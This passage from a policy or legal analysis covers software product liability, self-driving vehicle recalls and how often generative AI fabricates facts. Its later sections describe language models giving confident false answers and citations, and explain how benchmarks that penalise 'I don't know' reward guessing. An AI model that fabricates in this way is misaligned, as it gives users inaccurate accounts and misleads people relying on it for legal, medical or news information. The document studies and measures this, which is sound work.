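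An earlier model contained the same programming mistake, but its hardware switches stopped the beam from firing in the wrong configuration. AECL had removed those switches from the Therac-25 and relied on software. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who investigated the accidents for the magazine *Computer* in 1993, found that AECL's safety analysis had put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, with no justification for the figure.

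The FDA declared the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine defective in May 1986. Another patient received a fatal overdose the following January because of a different bug, in which a counter returned to zero on every 256th pass and made the program skip a safety check. American and Canadian regulators then halted routine treatment until the manufacturer, AECL, had added independent hardware protection. The lawsuits ended in settlements, so no court ruled on the software.

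A jury considered faulty software in *Bookout v. Toyota*. In September 2007, Jean Bookout was leaving an Oklahoma highway when her 2005 Camry failed to slow down and hit an embankment, seriously injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Toyota said Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal. Michael Barr, a software expert who had spent many months studying Toyota's code, testified that a single corrupted bit of memory could shut down the task that controlled the throttle and leave the throttle open. The same task also ran some of the safety checks that should have caught the fault.

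Nobody could prove that this had happened in Bookout's car, because such a fault can occur without leaving a trace. NASA engineers had earlier looked for an electronic cause of sudden acceleration in Toyotas and found none, but they warned that their search did not rule one out. In October 2013 the jury nevertheless found against Toyota and awarded $3 million in compensation. Toyota settled before the jurors could consider punitive damages. *Bookout* sets no precedent because it was a state trial court verdict with no appeal, but it shows that jurors may accept evidence of a dangerous design even when nobody can reproduce the failure. In the X-car case, by contrast, the judge had given great weight to tests that failed to reproduce the skids.

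### The case for sparing software

Most commentators accept that some software errors are inevitable, and Musser describes a widespread fear that liability for them would be crushing. A bottler is liable even if it is inevitable that some bottles burst, so inevitability alone is a weak defence. The stronger argument is that a bug can affect every customer at once. A bottler can predict and insure against the annual cost of bottles that burst one at a time, but a single bad update can lead to billions of dollars in claims in one morning. This problem is usually smaller for physical injuries, because fewer people are hurt and fewer still can show that the software was responsible.

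Defenders of the exemption also point out that software is easy to fix. If developers can correct a mistake within hours, it may be better to let them release programs early and repair them later. That is sensible for a misplaced button, but a later repair doesn't help someone the program has already injured. Under the Hand formula, the low cost of a precaution is also a reason to require it. Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier, whom Musser quotes, thought CrowdStrike could have avoided a major failure by sending its update first to 1 percent of users and then to 10 percent. The repair was not especially easy, since many of the crashed computers could not download the correction and somebody had to restart them by hand.

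A third concern is that liability would slow innovation. *Tort Liability for Software Developers* (2009) argues that the economic case for strict liability suits mass-produced goods such as tyres, but not every type of software. Dickinson warns that early laws aimed at a particular technology discourage experiments and favour large incumbents, who help to write them. But Dickinson would rely on ordinary tort law instead, so the argument does not support a special exemption for software. The Ninth Circuit accepted in the mushroom case that strict liability may inhibit innovation in physical products, but considered this tolerable.

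Reformers disagree about where to limit a new duty. Most proposals that Musser reviews would make developers liable only for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that attackers can exploit. In 2017 Russian-backed hackers spread the destructive NotPetya program through a Ukrainian company's accounting software. The company could probably have done nothing to stop them, yet it might have to pay under these proposals, while CrowdStrike would not, because its failure involved no attacker. Musser would instead hold developers to a professional standard, as malpractice law does with lawyers, and allow claims for financial loss only from customers who have a contract with the developer or a relationship close to one. This is a better way to prevent unlimited claims, though it would not help people like the British branch operators unless courts decided their relationship was close enough.

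Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, thinks AI is similar enough to traditional products that tort law needs only targeted changes. One suggestion is to treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make strict liability apply. The label fits poorly, because every copy of a model has the same training and there may be no specification that the data failed to meet. It would also be a bigger change than "targeted" suggests, because developers would be liable without any comparison of costs and benefits.

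### When the chatbot writes the false statement

Suppose a chatbot tells a forager that a death cap, a deadly mushroom, is safe to eat, and the forager eats it and needs a liver transplant. The economic loss rule would not bar the forager's claim, because the injury is physical. It would still bar many claims over a court decision the chatbot invented, because the harm there is usually lost money or embarrassment. The terms of service might require the forager to arbitrate, but they probably could not limit damages for the injury, and they would not bind a friend who had shared the meal.

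Section 230 would probably not protect the company either, since its own system wrote the answer. The company would have a better argument if the chatbot had only quoted someone else's website. Much AI writing falls between these two cases, because a summary can distort a source without inventing anything.

The most serious remaining obstacle is the rule that information is not a product. Some courts have ruled that chatbot apps can be products, and European law expressly treats software marketed from 9 December 2026 as a product. An American company could still argue that the sentence about the mushroom is an idea even if the app is a product, just as the Ninth Circuit separated a book's paper from its contents. The forager would reply that a tool for identifying mushrooms had failed to do its job, and the court said that software that fails in this way might resemble a compass. This reply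 is more convincing for an app sold to identify mushrooms than for a general-purpose chatbot.

Even if strict liability is unavailable, a negligence claim against the chatbot's developer is stronger than the one against Putnam. The court did not require Putnam to check a book that other people had written, but the developer built the system that wrote the answer and can test it before release. Free speech would still matter, though in a somewhat different way than in 1991. Liability would not scare an author out of publishing the answer, because no person wrote it, but it might lead the company to make its chatbot refuse all questions about wild mushrooms, including the many it would have answered correctly.

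## Automated driving: recalling software that is usually right

American recall law readily applies to driving software as part of a vehicle. Since 2023, Tesla, Cruise and Waymo have each recalled software that handles most situations correctly but occasionally makes a particular mistake. Chatbots that fabricate fail in a similar way. About a dozen known incidents were often enough to prompt a recall, and in two cases a single incident was enough.

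### Tesla: two recalls it disagreed with

Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta steers, brakes and accelerates on city streets, but a human driver must supervise it. In January 2023 NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety agency, asked Tesla to recall the software because of four behaviours. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023), a car might drive through an intersection late in a yellow light, stop too briefly at a stop sign, adjust its speed poorly when the limit changed, or go straight from a turn-only lane.

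The recall covered 362,758 cars. Tesla knew of 18 possibly related warranty claims and no injuries. That is about one claim per 20,000 cars, but this is a poor measure of how often the software erred, because few owners would make a warranty claim over a hasty stop. Tesla did not accept the agency's analysis and stressed that drivers were responsible for intervening, but it agreed to a recall and began sending out a software update in March.

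The central issue in Tesla's second recall was whether drivers actually supervise such systems. NHTSA had been investigating Autopilot, an older system designed mainly for highways, since August 2021. *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) describes the agency's analysis of 956 crashes. NHTSA set aside 489 of them, for reasons such as Autopilot being off or another vehicle being at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of a Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to react to. In another 111, the driver had accidentally switched off Autopilot's steering and the car left the road. In the other 145, the car left a slippery road. The 467 crashes killed 14 people and injured 54.

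NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did enough of the driving to make people overconfident, while its checks on their attention were too weak. Like GM's overloaded trucks, the cars were defective partly because the company should have expected drivers to misuse them. The agency's summary contains no crash rate per mile. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) covers 2,031,220 cars, nearly all the Teslas on American roads at the time. Tesla disagreed with the agency again, but promised to make warnings more prominent, add extra checks, and suspend drivers from Autopilot if they repeatedly failed to pay attention.

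### Cruise: once in 10 million to 100 million miles

Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, recalled the software in 950 driverless cars after one accident. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked hard but also hit her. The software misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car pulled over as programmed, dragging her about 20 feet.

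Unusually, Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates the risk from the fault. After three weeks of searching old driving data and running simulations, the company calculated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A typical American car covers about 11,000 miles a year, so its owner would wait between 900 and 9,000 years for such a collision. Like Intel's 27,000 years, that figure is for a single user. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year in total, so if every vehicle had the same fault, there would be between 32,000 and 320,000 such collisions annually.

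The lower end of Cruise's estimated risk also looks optimistic. Its driverless cars had driven roughly five million miles by then. At a rate of one collision per 100 million miles, the chance of at least one collision over that distance was about 5 percent, compared with 39 percent at one per 10 million.

Cruise had already taken its driverless cars off the road, two days after California suspended its permits. It wrote an update that would have kept the car still after the impact, and described the recall as a voluntary step to improve transparency. But in 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million because its first reports of the accident had left out the dragging. Recall law depends heavily on what companies choose to report, and a chatbot company would have even more control over the evidence, since most fabrications leave no physical trace.

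### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, has issued eight recalls. The first three, in 2024 and 2025, followed minor collisions with a towed pickup truck, a utility pole, and gates and chains.

The fourth recall concerned school buses. American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights, because children may be crossing the road. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to an August 2025 software release that changed how the system predicted the behaviour of other road users. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid obstructing buses. After the release, a car would stop correctly for a school bus, then misclassify itself as obstructing the bus and drive on while the lights were still flashing.

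Waymo identified 12 traffic citations linked to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. The Austin school district in Texas counted 19 illegal passings. The Robot Report reports that five of these came after Waymo had assured the district that an update would fix the problem. NHTSA had opened an investigation in October, and Tanya Topka, the head of its defects office, asked Waymo whether it planned to file a recall for the fix. Waymo decided on 2 December to file one.

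This table sets the school bus recall beside three later ones.

| Recall decided | What the cars did | Vehicles | Known incidents | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Drove on before a school bus had switched off its red lights | 3,067 | 12 citations | Software update |
| April 2026 | Slowed but did not stop for deep water on faster roads | 3,791 | 1 | Limits on where and when cars drive, pending a final remedy |
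| June 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones at speed | 3,871 | 13 | Software update and operational changes |
| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 11 | No freeway driving, pending a final remedy |

The flood recall in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) followed a single event, in which an empty car detected floodwater and drove into it at reduced speed. Waymo decided on the recall four days later. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the closed-lane recall and a second one in November, for cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Waymo had already fixed the second fault with an update.

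### A recall in which nothing goes back

When Tesla recalled Full Self-Driving, its chief executive, Elon Musk, complained that the word "recall" was anachronistic for an update sent over the internet. The word does fit poorly with what happens to the car. Waymo finished updating its fleet on 17 November 2025, more than three weeks before it filed the school bus recall. Because it owned every affected car, it had no other owners to write to.

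The recall still had a purpose, because a company that recalls its software must describe the fault, its response and the remedy in a report to NHTSA, which can then check whether the remedy works. If the company quietly changes the software instead, it need not tell anyone what was wrong.

Quarterly recall reports count how many vehicles have received the remedy. Tesla's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that by January 2026 the company had updated 2,007,492 of the cars in the Autopilot recall, or 98.8 percent. Ordinary recalls rarely reach that rate because many owners never take their cars to a dealer. But the figure does not measure whether the new warnings made drivers pay attention.

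If NHTSA doubts a remedy, it can open a "recall query". It opened one on Autopilot in April 2024 after learning of 20 more crashes in updated cars. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) also criticizes part of the remedy because it worked only if owners switched it on and drivers could easily undo it. Twenty crashes among two million cars prove little without an estimate of how many to expect. The agency's own tests are stronger evidence. With the camera covered, it found that the update made no difference to when the warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

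The agency opened a similar query into Waymo's school bus update in November 2026. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said that every car had the fix (Claims Journal 2026, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*). Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is encouraging, though the period includes the summer holidays and police do not catch every offence.

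The construction-zone remedy worked for less time. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), every driverless car had the new software by 29 June. The 11 incidents behind the closed-lane recall began on 1 October. A company can repair software faster than a wheel, but it is harder to know that the repair covers every situation where the fault might appear. An update can also create a fault, as the August 2025 release did. The same would be true of a chatbot, so a test of its fabrication rate would need repeating whenever the company changed the model.

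NHTSA does not insist on a recall for every error. It investigated a Tesla feature that lets owners summon a parked car by phone and found 159 incidents, including 97 crashes, far more than the number behind any Waymo recall in the table. But owners had used the feature millions of times, and the crashes were mostly low-speed bumps into gates, posts and parked cars, with no injuries. NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026) cites the incidents' low frequency and severity as the reasons for closing the case. Tesla had meanwhile issued six updates without calling any of them a recall.

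### Counting human crashes

Waymo defends its safety record mainly by arguing that people drive worse. A 2024 study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the company's first 7.1 million driverless miles with human driving in the same areas. Waymo's cars were in 0.6 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, about 80 percent fewer than the 2.80 for human-driven vehicles. For all crashes reported to the police, the rates were 2.1 for Waymo and 4.68 for human-driven vehicles.

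Waymo has since reported larger reductions for the worst crashes. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* cites the company's claim of 80 percent fewer injury crashes and 91 percent fewer serious ones than human drivers. Rivers notes that the claimed reduction in serious crashes had reached 95 percent by September 2026.

To build a human baseline, researchers take police reports of crashes in the places where the driverless cars operate, leave out vehicles such as heavy trucks, and divide the number of crashed vehicles by official estimates of how many miles people drive there. They count vehicles rather than crashes because a collision between two cars is a crash for both. Counting it once for humans but once for each Waymo involved would make the human rate look too low.

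The most awkward step is adjusting for crashes that nobody reports to the police. Driverless car companies must report even minor contact to NHTSA, while two drivers who scrape bumpers may just exchange phone numbers. NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Correcting for this raises the human rate by nearly half, so the size of Waymo's advantage depends partly on an estimate. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 1.9 per million miles, still three times Waymo's.

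Other differences are harder to remove. Waymo chooses where its cars drive and can keep them off the road in bad weather. Its cars are also newer and better maintained than the average car, which may prevent some crashes regardless of who or what is driving. Luigi Di Lillo and colleagues at the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo partly addressed these differences by comparing Waymo's liability claims over 25.3 million miles with those of people driving recent models. Waymo had 90 percent fewer injury claims. Liability claims are probably better than police-reported crashes for judging blame, since those crashes include ones in which someone runs into a stationary Waymo. But Waymo supplied data and authors for both studies.

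Rare outcomes need far more driving. Kusano and colleagues later estimated from 56.7 million miles that Waymo had 85 percent fewer serious-injury crashes, but the plausible range ran from 39 to 99 percent. For deaths, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND worked out the minimum in 2016. Americans suffered about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. If a driverless fleet were exactly that dangerous, the chance of no deaths in *m* miles would be

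e^(−0.0000000109 × *m*)

which falls to 5 percent at about 275 million miles. A fleet would have to drive that far without a single death to show with 95 percent confidence that it was safer than people, and further if anybody died.

### Why being safer on average is not enough

Before deciding on the school bus recall, Waymo's safety board reviewed how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Waymo did not publish the rates in its report, but surveys of American bus drivers suggest that motorists do it tens of millions of times a year. Waymo recalled the software even though its vehicles might well have compared favourably with human drivers.

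Under the *Wheels* test, a part is defective if it fails a significant number of times in normal operation, even if the car performs well in other ways. An unusually crashworthy car with a steering column that sometimes snaps would still need a recall. Requiring a recall is also sensible policy when the fault can be fixed without making the car worse at other things. Waymo can teach its software to wait for a school bus without giving up its advantage in avoiding cyclists.

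Software also repeats its mistakes in a way that a population of drivers does not. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between the cones into freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Seven human drivers would be unlikely to make the same mistake on the same day unless the road was confusing. In Austin, the school district's police said that about 98 percent of drivers cited for passing a stopped school bus were not cited again, whereas Waymo's cars kept passing them. The comparison is a little unfair, because a fleet meets far more school buses than any one driver does. The number of violations per stopped bus would be more informative than the number of citations or the rate per mile, for the same reason that inflator ruptures should be counted per deployment.

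The average crash rate matters more when the remedy takes cars off the road. On the 2024 figures, moving a million miles of city driving from Waymo to human drivers would add about two injury crashes, so a long suspension over a fault that has hurt nobody could do more harm than good. California's November 2026 decision to ban Waymo from its freeways is harder to criticise on this ground, because the 2024 study covered only surface streets and the state was worried about construction workers, who bear the risk without choosing to ride.

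### Britain's careful and competent driver

Comparing software with the average human driver also sets a rather low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher one by requiring the government to write safety principles for self-driving vehicles. The principles must be designed to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make the roads safer overall than they would be without them.

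The phrase resembles the test for careless driving in British criminal law, which is based on what one would expect of a competent and careful driver. A court can apply that test to a particular manoeuvre, but turning it into a crash rate is much harder because police records do not sort drivers into careful and careless ones. If careful drivers have half as many injury crashes as the average, Waymo's 0.6 per million miles would compare with 1.4, and its advantage would shrink from about 80 percent to 57 percent. If they have a fifth as many, Waymo's rate would be slightly higher than theirs.

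To qualify as self-driving under the Act, a vehicle must be able to travel both safely and legally. "Legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence, so a system that regularly ignored a stop signal could fail even if it never hit anyone. The Act gives no number for an acceptable risk and leaves that judgment to the government, which can suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation. In 2025 the government planned to have the full system in force in the second half of 2027.

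### Benavides v. Tesla

Autopilot has led to lawsuits as well as a recall. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

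McGee settled with the victims, who also sued Tesla. The company blamed McGee alone, pointing out that he had kept his foot on the accelerator, which stopped Autopilot from braking. The claimants replied that Tesla had designed Autopilot for controlled-access highways but let drivers use it on other roads, monitored their attention poorly and exaggerated what the system could do. NHTSA's reasoning was similar in the Autopilot recall, which came more than four years after the crash. Judge Beth Bloom dismissed a manufacturing defect claim before trial but let the jury decide the design and warning claims.

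In August 2025 the federal jury in Miami found Tesla liable on both. Juries do not explain their verdicts, but this one evidently thought that McGee's carelessness did not excuse a design that made such carelessness more dangerous. It assessed the claimants' losses at $129 million and assigned 33 percent of the responsibility to Tesla and the rest to McGee. It then added $200 million in punitive damages:

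$129 million × 0.33 + $200 million = about $243 million

The claimants had to prove that a defect contributed to this crash. They did not have to show how many crashes Autopilot caused per million miles, or that it was more dangerous than an unassisted driver, so a company with an excellent average safety record could lose a similar case.

Tesla asked for a new trial or a smaller award. It argued that an agreement between the parties capped punitive damages at three times Tesla's share of the compensation, which would have reduced them to about $128 million. The claimants calculated the cap from the full $129 million in compensation, which would put it well above the jury's award. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla had said after the trial that it would appeal. An appeal would go to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

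## How often generative AI fabricates and how the rate is measured

Investigators could count Waymo's school bus violations because police had issued citations for them. Most fabrications leave no such record, so the evidence on how often they happen comes almost entirely from tests. In tests published in 2026, the rate ranged from zero to 96 percent. Differences between models account for some of this spread, but much of it comes from what the testers asked and how they counted fabrications.

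### Why language models fabricate

A chatbot relies on a language model, a program that learns from a huge amount of text to produce similar text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces fabrication to two stages of training. In the first, the model learns patterns. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but knowing a thousand birthdays doesn't help a model predict another. The training text may mention Einstein's birthday many times but an obscure person's only once, in an obituary. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under simplified conditions, a model's error rate on such facts after this first stage will be at least roughly the share of them that appeared only once in the training text. If 20 percent of birthdays appeared only once, the model should get at least roughly 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

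The second stage should teach the model to answer "I don't know" when it doesn't have the answer, but the usual tests discourage this. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for that response. A model asked for someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point if it guesses and no chance if it declines to answer. Developers use these scores to choose between versions of a model, so they tend to keep the ones that guess.

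*Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's summary of research mostly by its own employees, concludes that fabrication is not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain. This weakens any defence based on comment k, which protects only products that nobody can make safe. But declining to answer also makes a product less useful.

### What abstaining costs

Suppose a model is asked 100 questions. It has a 95 percent chance of correctly answering each of the first 60, a 60 percent chance for each of the next 20, and a 10 percent chance for each of the last 20. If it can tell these groups apart, its developer can choose how many questions it should attempt. The last three columns show scores, with one point for each right answer and a penalty subtracted for each wrong one.

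| Policy | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Score, no penalty | Score, 1-point penalty | Score, 9-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 71 | 29 | 0 | 71 | 42 | −190 |
| Skip the 20 least certain | 69 | 11 | 20 | 69 | 58 | −30 |
| Answer only the 60 most certain | 57 | 3 | 40 | 57 | 54 | 30 |

Skipping the 20 least certain questions gives up two right answers to avoid 18 wrong ones, which is worthwhile for almost any purpose. Skipping the next 20 gives up 12 right answers to avoid eight wrong ones, which makes sense for drug doses but not for a pub quiz. As with the Hand formula, the best policy depends on how much harm an error does.

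Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for errors in the question itself. If a correct answer earns one point and an error loses nine, a model with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − 9(1 − *p*) points on average by answering, which is positive only when *p* is above 0.9.

Real models show the same trade-off. OpenAI compared two of its own on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered almost every question, getting 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52 percent of the questions and got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong. The older model scores higher on accuracy, although it gave almost three times as many false answers.

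*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a similar experiment with all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The researchers had Google's Gemini 3 Pro answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Wrong answers fell from 28 to 9 percent, but right answers also fell, from 71 to 61 percent. Without this check, when the instructions set a penalty of three points for an error, Gemini and three rival models all scored below the zero they would have earned by never answering.

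### Recalling facts without sources

The company Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual recall, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best overall result in November 2026. It answered 79 percent of the questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 67, so it answered about 12 percent of all questions incorrectly.

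The published "hallucination rate" instead divides the wrong answers by all the questions the model did not get right, which for Fable 5.2 gives 12 ÷ 21, or about 57 percent. This measures how often a model answers wrongly when it should have admitted ignorance. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate, at about 4 percent. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that it answered at least 45 percent of the questions correctly, so its wrong answers were at most 4.2 percent of the remaining 55 percent, or 2.3 percent of all questions. Voss, however, took the rate to mean that the model fabricates 4.2 percent of the time.

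A model that can answer very few questions can also have a low rate by this definition. In September, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1 percent, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that must have declined nearly every question it could not answer.

The best models have improved. In April, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, an easier version of the test. It answered 57 percent of the questions correctly and about 37 percent incorrectly.

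### Working from supplied documents

A model that works from a supplied document relies less on recall, but it can still add details that the document does not contain. The software company Vectara ranks models by how often they do this when summarizing more than 7,700 articles of up to 24,000 words. An automated grader checks whether each article supports the model's summary. According to DEV.co's *Hallucination leaderboard*, the results apply only to summaries, and Vectara keeps the articles private. This prevents developers from training their models on the test, but it also means outsiders cannot check the grades.

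Other tests of this kind give very different results. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) tested models with questions about things absent from the supplied documents. GLM-4.5 never invented an answer when the documents were shorter, while the small model Granite-4-Tiny invented one 96.3 percent of the time when they were longer. Most other models also got worse as the documents grew.

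*Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026) reports how often models analysing a database made true statements that the data did not support. The rate, which was meant to show whether models were relying on memory, was zero for most of them and below 5 percent for the rest. It is not a fabrication rate, because a true statement is not a fabrication even if the model had no basis for it.

### Legal research

In an earlier study, Stanford researchers found that commercial legal research tools gave fabricated or otherwise unsupported answers to between 17 and 33 percent of queries. Those tools have since changed, so the figures are out of date.

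Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight models, each once the default in the free version of ChatGPT. They checked more than 8,000 citations against two legal databases, CourtListener and Westlaw. A citation counted as fabricated if the case did not exist or if its name and reference did not match. The fabrication rate fell from around 25 percent for the early models to 1.23 percent for a GPT-4o release from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

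These figures leave out citations to real cases that do not support the lawyer's point. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that testers should judge whether an authority supports the claim in the relevant court and at the relevant date, since a genuine citation can still mislead. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI fabrications, 933 of which (42 percent) involved a real authority that did not support the argument. The tracker cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers wrote with AI and got right.

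Demir also tested what models do when the right authority is missing. The test used 5,314 excerpts from court opinions. Each excerpt cited a case, but the description of that case's holding (what the court decided) had been removed. Models chose the removed holding from five candidates or answered "none of these". For 1,670 excerpts, Demir had replaced the correct candidate with a wrong one, so the right answer was "none of these". Six generative models picked a holding in 38 to 86 percent of those excerpts. Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of writing text, did so in 30 percent, but it also answered "none of these" for 26 percent of the excerpts whose candidates included the right holding. The generative models made that mistake less than 8 percent of the time.

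Neither study covers the strongest models of late 2026. Demir used cheaper models at low reasoning settings, and GPT-5.1 is about a year old.

### Medicine and news

In August 2026 Bodanki and colleagues posted a study of a generative AI tool built into hospital records. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports that doctors found the tool easy to use, but that it regularly invented clinical details and ignored most of the patient's record. "Twelve percent of time" is not a usable rate because it could mean an error in 12 percent of answers or in 12 percent of statements, which are very different. A fabrication rate also does not count omissions, although leaving out an allergy can hurt a patient as badly as inventing one.

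OpenAI has advertised that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5 percent fewer fabricated claims than its predecessor on high-stakes questions in medicine, law and finance, according to Claimer's *Public evidence library*. This relative reduction could mean a fall from 20 percent to 9.5 percent or from 2 percent to just under 1 percent. A hospital might accept a product with a rate just under 1 percent but refuse one with a rate of 9.5 percent.

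In the largest study of AI answers about news, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The rate depends on how serious a problem must be to count. The journalists found a major accuracy error in 20 percent of the answers and a significant problem of some kind in 45 percent, according to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*. They found at least some problem in 81 percent, according to The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*.

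In 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several chatbots 22 questions on news and civic matters every day for ten weeks and graded the answers by hand. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were reliable and that no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. The most common weaknesses included outdated figures and rules from one part of the United Kingdom presented as if they applied everywhere. These errors can mislead someone claiming a benefit, but many are closer to outdated information than to fabrication.

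### Claims, answers, conversations and users

The choice of exposure can change a rate as much as the choice of model. Aigazine, an AI news site, reports OpenAI's results for GPT-5.2 Thinking on thousands of prompts that resembled ordinary ChatGPT use. An AI grader with web access found 0.8 percent of claims incorrect and at least one major error in 5.8 percent of answers. If errors in different answers were independent, the rates for longer use would be:

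| Exposure | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|
| One factual claim | 0.8% |
| One answer (major errors only) | 5.8% |
| A conversation of five answers (major errors only) | 1 − 0.942⁵ = 26% |
| A user who receives 100 answers (major errors only) | 1 − 0.942¹⁰⁰ = 99.7% |

Errors within a conversation are not fully independent. *HalluHard* (2026) tracked wrong references from the first turn of a conversation and found that models repeated between 4 and 20 percent of them later. When errors cluster, fewer conversations contain one than the table suggests, but the people in those conversations get the same false statement more than once.

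The two reported measures can move in opposite directions. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives error rates for an earlier model, gpt-5-thinking, of 4.5 percent of claims and 4.8 percent of answers. Later results reported by Aigazine put the same model at 1.1 percent of claims and 7.3 percent of answers. The claim rate fell by about three-quarters while the answer rate rose by about half, mainly because the test had changed.

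Refusals also complicate the comparison. Models that write computer code sometimes invent software packages, and an attacker can publish a malicious package under the invented name. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) compares five models, using about 40,000 outputs from each. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest fabrication rate per package mentioned, at 5.02 percent, but the lowest per output, at 2.15 percent, because it refused almost a third of the prompts. Excluding the refusals raises its rate per output to about 3.1 percent.

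### Three divided by n

Showing that errors are very rare takes an enormous sample. Suppose a tester checks *n* answers and finds no errors. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of that result would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent, which for large samples is approximately

3 ÷ *n*

A tester who checks 300 answers and finds no errors can say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 1 percent. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000, which Pieces Technologies advertised for severe errors in its hospital summaries, takes about 300,000 error-free answers. At five minutes each, checking them would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years for one full-time employee. The estimate that a driverless fleet needs 275 million miles without a death uses the same calculation.

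One error raises the number of answers required to about 474,000. Three errors in 300,000 answers would match the target rate of 1 per 100,000, but the upper bound on the true rate would be about 2.6 per 100,000.

Few published tests are anywhere near large enough. If one of the code-writing models had invented no packages in its 40,000 outputs, the result would have shown only that its rate was below about one in 13,000. Full Fact's design produces up to 1,540 answers per chatbot, but to only 22 questions. Repeating a question shows whether the answer changes, but shows little about how the chatbot would handle a different one.

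### Grading errors and model updates

Automated grading makes large samples practical, but when fabrications are very rare, the grader's mistakes can far outnumber them. Suppose a system fabricates in one answer in 100,000, and the grader wrongly flags one sound answer in 1,000. A sample of 300,000 answers would contain about three fabrications and produce about 300 false alarms. A person could review all the flagged answers in about 25 hours, but would also need to check a sample of the answers that passed to look for fabrications the grader missed.

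Liu and colleagues measured both missed errors and false alarms by planting errors in legal documents. A checker built on GPT-5 caught 84.4 percent of the errors overall, but only 52.8 percent of wrong page references. Its scores imply that about six in ten of its alarms were false, even though roughly a quarter of the citations in the test were faulty. Missed errors also increase the sample a tester needs. If a grader flags no errors in a sample, the tester needs about 300,000 answers to support a claim that the error rate is below one in 100,000 if the grader catches every error, and about 355,000 if it catches 84.4 percent.

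*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes an automated grader that uses human-labelled fabrications as examples and agrees with human judgments notably more often than earlier automated methods. Even a consistent grader may be better at ranking models than at measuring how often each one fabricates.

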